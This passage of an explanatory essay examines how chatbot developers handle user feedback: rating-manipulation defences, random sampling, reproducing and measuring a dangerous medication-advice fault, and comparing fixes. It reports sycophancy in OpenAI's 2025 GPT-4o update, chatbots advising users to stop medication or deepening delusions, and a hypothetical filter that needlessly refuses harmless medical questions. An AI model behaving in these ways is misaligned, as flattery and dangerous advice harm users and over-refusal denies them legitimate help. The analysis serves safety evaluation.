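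This method would miss many safety problems. People on the left and the right may be equally pleased with a dangerous six-day schedule for stopping seizure medicine, so the schedule would get a high *i*ₙ and an *f*ₙ near zero. A nurse who gave low ratings to many dangerous answers would look like a harsh rater. Community Notes also filters out raters who keep disagreeing with the final verdicts, and a similar filter could remove the nurse.

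The basic model can also represent only one line of disagreement. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that X chose a single dimension to avoid reading too much into ratings from what was then a small group of contributors. The researchers used 200 dimensions for their own study of 406,181 raters. Disputes about a chatbot's safety may divide patients from doctors or teenagers from parents, and agreement between political opponents reveals little about those disputes.

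Organised raters can still interfere. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* simulated a minority of raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes, and concluded that the Community Notes algorithm was vulnerable to them. According to *Gaming Consensus* (2026), X has added further protections, such as software that detects cliques of raters and a waiting period to collect more ratings.

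Another possible improvement is to combine cross-group agreement with reliability weights. After accounting for ideology, the standard model gives every rater equal weight in judging quality. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) instead estimates how closely each person's ratings follow the quality of the notes. On heavily rated notes, its model matched the standard model's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings. In partly simulated attacks, it also substantially reduced how far a coordinated group could shift a note's score. But it has to infer quality from the ratings themselves, so it would not help the nurse if nearly everyone else liked the dangerous answers.

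### Asking a random sample

All these defences are meant to repair ratings from people who chose to send them. A developer can instead choose whom to ask for ratings. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer a rating and 90% are positive. If an organised group adds 300 negative ratings, the positive share falls to 900 out of 1,300, or 69%.

Suppose the developer draws 1,000 people at random from 1,000,000 users. On average, the sample will include 0.3 of the 300 organisers, and 74% of the time it will include none. Each organiser in the sample lowers the result by at most about 0.1 percentage points, far less than the ordinary sampling error of about two points either way.

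The calculation assumes that everyone answers. If all the organisers reply but only 1% of other users do, the developer has to invite about 100,000 people to get 1,000 ordinary replies. Those invited will include about 30 organisers, whose replies will lower the positive share to roughly 87%. Short questions and a reminder would raise the response rate.

The group could also create fake accounts. To push the sample down to 69%, it would need about 300,000 on top of the million real ones, or 1,000 per member. The developer can make this harder by sampling only from accounts with a history of normal use, but this leaves out new users.

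Requesting ratings at random can also protect training. If the developer trains only on ratings it has requested, and requests them in one of every 1,000 conversations, an attacker needs about 100,000 conversations to submit 100 hostile ratings. A cap on conversations per account would then limit hostile ratings much more than it does when users can rate any conversation.

Randomly chosen users enjoy flattery as much as anyone else, so sampling users at random doesn't make their approval a safe target for training. Random samples also tend to miss rare problems. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 would be absent from about nine in ten samples of 1,000 people, so the developer still needs a feedback button that anyone can use.

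The same limit applies to complaints from small groups. About 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, so a random sample of 1,000 users would have included about one of them. OpenAI could have drawn a separate random sample of GPT-4o users to find out whether the campaigners represented the rest.

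## How a report leads to a tested correction

A developer can learn from a complaint without training a model on it. Staff use the complaint to choose a conversation to examine, and a qualified person decides whether the answer was wrong. This review matters because users also complain about good advice, such as being told to call a doctor before stopping a medicine.

In March 2025, a woman told the US Federal Trade Commission that ChatGPT had advised her son, who had a "delusional breakdown", to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents. According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, the agency received seven complaints alleging that chatbots had caused or worsened delusions and paranoia.

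In ten days, the chatbot with a million chats a day received six reports about stopping medicine, up from the usual one. The man with epilepsy sent one of them.

### Confirming and reproducing the fault

A doctor reads the six conversations and finds dangerous advice in four. Of the other two users, one had asked about a vitamin tablet that is safe to stop taking, and one had misread a warning as encouragement. The developer should write to the four users at once, without waiting to explain the cause, because they may be following the advice. If a relative sends the complaint, as in the American case, staff may first have to ask for the conversation.

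Engineers then try to reproduce the bad answer. They need the same model version, the same standing instructions, anything the chatbot had stored about the user, and all the earlier messages. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on, so a question copied out of a long chat may get a safe answer when asked alone. According to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, one reason is that the oldest messages drop out when a chat grows longer than the model can process. If the man mentioned his epilepsy at the start and asked for a schedule hundreds of messages later, the model may have answered without that information.

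An engineer may also fail to reproduce a reported fault by chance. If the same conversation produces dangerous advice in 5% of attempts, an engineer who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing only safe answers. With 100 attempts, that chance falls below 1%.

### Measuring the fault and finding its cause

The team can't estimate from six reports how many people received such advice, so it needs a random sample of conversations. Software removes names and selects conversations about stopping a medicine, about 1,000 a day. A second program checks 3,000 of them for dangerous advice and flags 86. Doctors read those 86 and find that 27 are dangerous and the rest are safe. Relying on the software's count would have overestimated the problem about threefold.

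The software also misses some dangerous answers. It found 27 in the sample, so if it catches 90% of the answers that doctors have already judged dangerous, the sample probably contains about 30. That is 1% of chats about stopping a medicine, or ten a day, plausibly between about six and 14. This method also limits the intrusion on users' privacy, because the doctors read 86 conversations instead of 3,000.

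OpenAI uses AI judges to look for misbehaviour across millions of conversations in several languages. The judges find problems that users describe, problems suggested by a change in the user's tone, and some that users don't seem to notice. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models often fail to recognise the faults that users point out, so people still need to check a sample of the judges' decisions.

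Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's October 2025 estimates that, in a given week, 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT, and 0.15% express suicidal intent. With more than 800 million users, those shares come to at least 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. To check a fix, a developer also needs to know how many of these people get a harmful answer.

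To find the cause of the medication advice, engineers change one thing at a time. They could replay the four confirmed conversations 250 times each on several setups and get results like these:

| Setup | Dangerous answers in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Current model, current instructions | 60 |
| Current model, last month's instructions | 55 |
| Last month's model, current instructions | 8 |

The difference between 60 and 55 could easily be chance, so the new model is the main cause. The old model also did some harm, so bringing it back would reduce the problem but not end it.

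### Comparing the possible fixes

The times below are rough, except for the rollback, which is OpenAI's experience in April 2025:

| Fix | Speed | Reach | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to the previous model | About a day | Every user and every subject | Loses the new model's improvements and restores the old one's faults |
| Changed system instructions | Hours | Every chat in the developer's own product | Can alter unrelated answers |
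| Output filter | Days | Answers that the filter recognises | Blocks harmless answers and misses unfamiliar wording |
| Retraining on reviewed examples | Weeks | Every product that adopts the new model | Can change other behaviour, so it needs full testing |
| Restricting a feature | Hours to days | People who use that feature | Takes it away from those who use it safely |

A developer can combine these corrections. In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI changed the model's instructions first because that was quick, then rolled the model back. For the medication fault, the team might instruct the model the same day to tell people to see their doctor before changing a dose, while also starting work on retraining.

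A rollback would be harder to justify here than it was for GPT-4o, because the fault affects about ten answers in a million and the new model may not have some worse faults that the old one had. The case for a rollback would be stronger if the new model lacked those improvements or if the instruction failed to help.

Filters and restrictions can be narrower. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time, and a router that redirects sensitive conversations. The router has side effects too, since supporters of GPT-4o objected when the service switched models mid-conversation. OpenAI can also restrict a customised GPT by stopping its distribution, and the builder can then correct the problem or appeal. If most of the dangerous medication advice came from one such chatbot, stopping its distribution would be the least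 disruptive fix.

For retraining, doctors would write good answers to the four confirmed requests and to many similar ones. The model would learn from these answers, and the users' complaints would only show where such answers were needed.

### Testing for new refusals

Staff can turn the confirmed conversations into test cases and have doctors add more, for example 60 requests about other medicines. Staff should use half of these cases to design the fix and save the rest for the final test. Rewordings of the same request should all go in the same half. Otherwise, a model could pass by learning how to handle that one request.

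If a test contains only dangerous cases, in which the chatbot should warn the user or decline, a chatbot that refused every question about stopping a medicine would get a perfect score. It would also refuse to help a woman whose doctor has told her to take an antibiotic for seven days and who wants to know whether the first day counts. Someone with a doctor's written plan for coming off a steroid couldn't get help putting the dates in a calendar.

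The measure that reveals this is the refusal rate on harmless medical questions, before and after the fix. Doctors should choose the questions, including many that resemble the dangerous ones. The results might look like this:

| Version | Dangerous answers to risky requests | Refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 6% | 2% |
| Current model with a filter on all advice about stopping medicines | 0% | 40% |
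| Model retrained on doctors' answers | 0.5% | 3% |

If 900 of the 1,000 daily chats about stopping a medicine are harmless, the filter would raise refusals of those chats from 18 a day to 360 to prevent ten dangerous answers. Retraining would prevent about nine of the ten and add only nine refusals. Some refusals are also dangerous, because a person with a severe rash from a new medicine who asks whether to stop it needs to be told to get medical help immediately.

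The test has to be large. To distinguish a 3% refusal rate from 2% reliably, the team needs about 3,800 harmless questions for each version. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 300 attempts, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 1%.

General tests would miss the filter's side effect. Chats about stopping a medicine are 0.1% of the total, so refusing 40% of them would raise the overall refusal rate by only about 0.04 percentage points.

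OpenAI ran a general test of this kind in 2026, when it gave its models summaries of safety-related context. OpenAI reports that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. This is good evidence that the summaries did not make responses worse in general, but it could not rule out new refusals on one narrow subject.

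The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower score for accuracy matters because a false summary could cause a needless refusal, for instance if a user asked about a relative's overdose and the summary said the user had overdosed.

Users also push developers to loosen safeguards. OpenAI eased some of ChatGPT's safeguards in February 2025 after users complained that they were too restrictive, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. A developer can check whether such a change goes too far by counting both dangerous answers and needless refusals.

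### Releasing the fix and answering the reporter

The team can give the retrained model to a random 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. The first stage can reveal widespread refusals, but it is too small to show that dangerous medication advice has become rarer, because even the old model would give this group only about 0.7 dangerous answers a week, and in many weeks would give none.

At 10%, the old model would give about seven a week. If the team checks all the relevant chats and finds at most one, the improvement is probably real, because the old model would have less than a 1% chance of doing that well.

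User reports are a slower check. If the fix did nothing, the developer would still receive two or fewer reports in ten days about 6% of the time, so it should keep counting longer. It should also watch for complaints about refusals, and repeat the random sample in case people have stopped reporting.

Finally, the developer tells the people who reported the fault what it found and changed. Adler found that Allan Brooks got no such answer from OpenAI's support team, whose replies did not address his evidence.

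In the medication example, about 100 people received dangerous advice during the first ten days, and only a handful reported it. The developer could search its stored conversations for the others and put a correction in each affected chat. Some users would dislike the search, but the correction might reach someone who is still following the advice, such as a user on the third day of a six-day schedule.

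### What OpenAI changed after April 2025

OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update because trial users liked it, despite its testers' doubts. In its explanation of 2 May 2025, OpenAI made several commitments about later releases:

- It would treat problems with hallucination (invented facts), deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, as it already did with other safety risks.
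- It would block a launch on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if A/B tests looked good.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process and improve its other tests.
- It would sometimes offer an early "alpha" version to users who volunteered to give direct feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

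OpenAI's commitment to act on testers' impressions addresses the April mistake most directly. But the company did not say how serious a tester's concern must be or who makes the final decision, so outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps that commitment. The alpha phase may help less with flattery, because volunteers could enjoy being flattered as much as the people in the A/B test did.

There is some outside evidence that later models improved. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an MIT lab, which had worked with OpenAI on a study of heavy ChatGPT users, found a newer model significantly better in simulated mental health crises. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026), Cox describes internal documents about contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human-like. Both findings are consistent with OpenAI's promises, but neither shows that a tester's objection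 has stopped a launch.

OpenAI had been slow to act on internal warnings before. After the earlier MIT study, its safety researchers had the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea made no progress until months later, after reports of how severely some users had suffered.

New safeguards also need testing after release. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found this failure. The alerts depend on software detecting a crisis, so parents may not learn that their teenager is in danger even if the company has promised to tell them.

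Anthropic made comparable promises after the three faults in Claude in 2025, but its tests still failed to reproduce the Claude Code problems of spring 2026. This shows that better tests had not removed the need for user complaints. It does not prove that Anthropic broke its promises, because the 2026 problems had different causes.

### Who reads the conversations

People at OpenAI, or working for it, read chats for several purposes, and little is known about how many chats each group handles or how long it takes:

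| How a chat reaches them | Who reads it | Purpose | Known delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user reports it | A "trained team of experts", with automated systems | To decide whether the content is a problem | UK target of 10 business days |
| Software detects a plan to harm others | A "small team" trained on the usage policies | To decide whether to act against the user | Unknown |
| OpenAI selects it for quality review | Hundreds of contractors | To rate and improve ChatGPT's answers | Unknown |

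Companies have to make different decisions about chats that software detects and chats that users report. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company may revoke a user's access when it detects possible planning of violence. A report about medication advice concerns what the chatbot said, so banning the man with epilepsy would not correct the problem. A company can therefore have a large team for detecting dangerous users and still lack the staff time to investigate dangerous answers.

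The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. This is a serious warning about review capacity, but the article gives no figures for the workload or delays in handling user reports.

There are too many users in distress for people to read every chat. OpenAI would need about 5,700 reviewers, each working 35 hours a week, to spend ten minutes on one chat from each of the 1.2 million people who express suicidal intent in a week. Software therefore has to decide which chats reviewers read first, and users whose chats it wrongly ranks low wait longer.

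More reviewers would help only if they did the work themselves. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Contractors Hired To Humanise ChatGPT Were Caught Using AI* (2026) reports that contractors reviewing OpenAI-related AI outputs lost their jobs or their places on projects for using AI tools despite explicit bans. If a reviewer copies an AI's verdict, the developer loses the independent judgement it is paying for, and the verdict may repeat the mistake the reviewer was meant to find. The developer could add answers that doctors have already assessed to each reviewer's queue and check how often the reviewer agrees with the doctors.

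### What reviewers need and what users expect

Cox revealed Project Lily, the quality review, in September 2026, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million users. The project's contractors read real prompts and sometimes whole conversations. They summarise what the user wants, then rate and criticise several possible answers. They don't see usernames, but some prompts contain sensitive details, and some come with a summary of the user's "memories" that can include where the person may live.

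Many of these users probably don't expect a person to read their chats. Some ask ChatGPT not to share what they write, and a person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their chats. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and can remove too much or too little when it has little context. Contractors on Project Lily have instructions to escalate tasks that contain personal information or raise possible safety concerns.

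In the medication example, a doctor could not judge whether a six-day schedule was dangerous if the filter had removed the name of the medicine or the dose. If the filter left in a rare diagnosis and the name of a small town, the doctor might be able to identify the patient.

Users who report a chat have more reason to expect that someone will read it than users whose chats are sampled at random. The report form should still say plainly that a person may read the conversation, and it should let the user remove unrelated parts. For random samples, the developer could ask users for permission in advance, although those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

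The developer also needs to keep test cases long after it closes the report. It can rewrite each one with a different age, job and place while preserving the medicine, the dose and the order of the messages. Engineers should run the rewritten chat on the faulty model to check that it still produces the dangerous advice. They can then delete the original chat once any appeal or investigation has ended.
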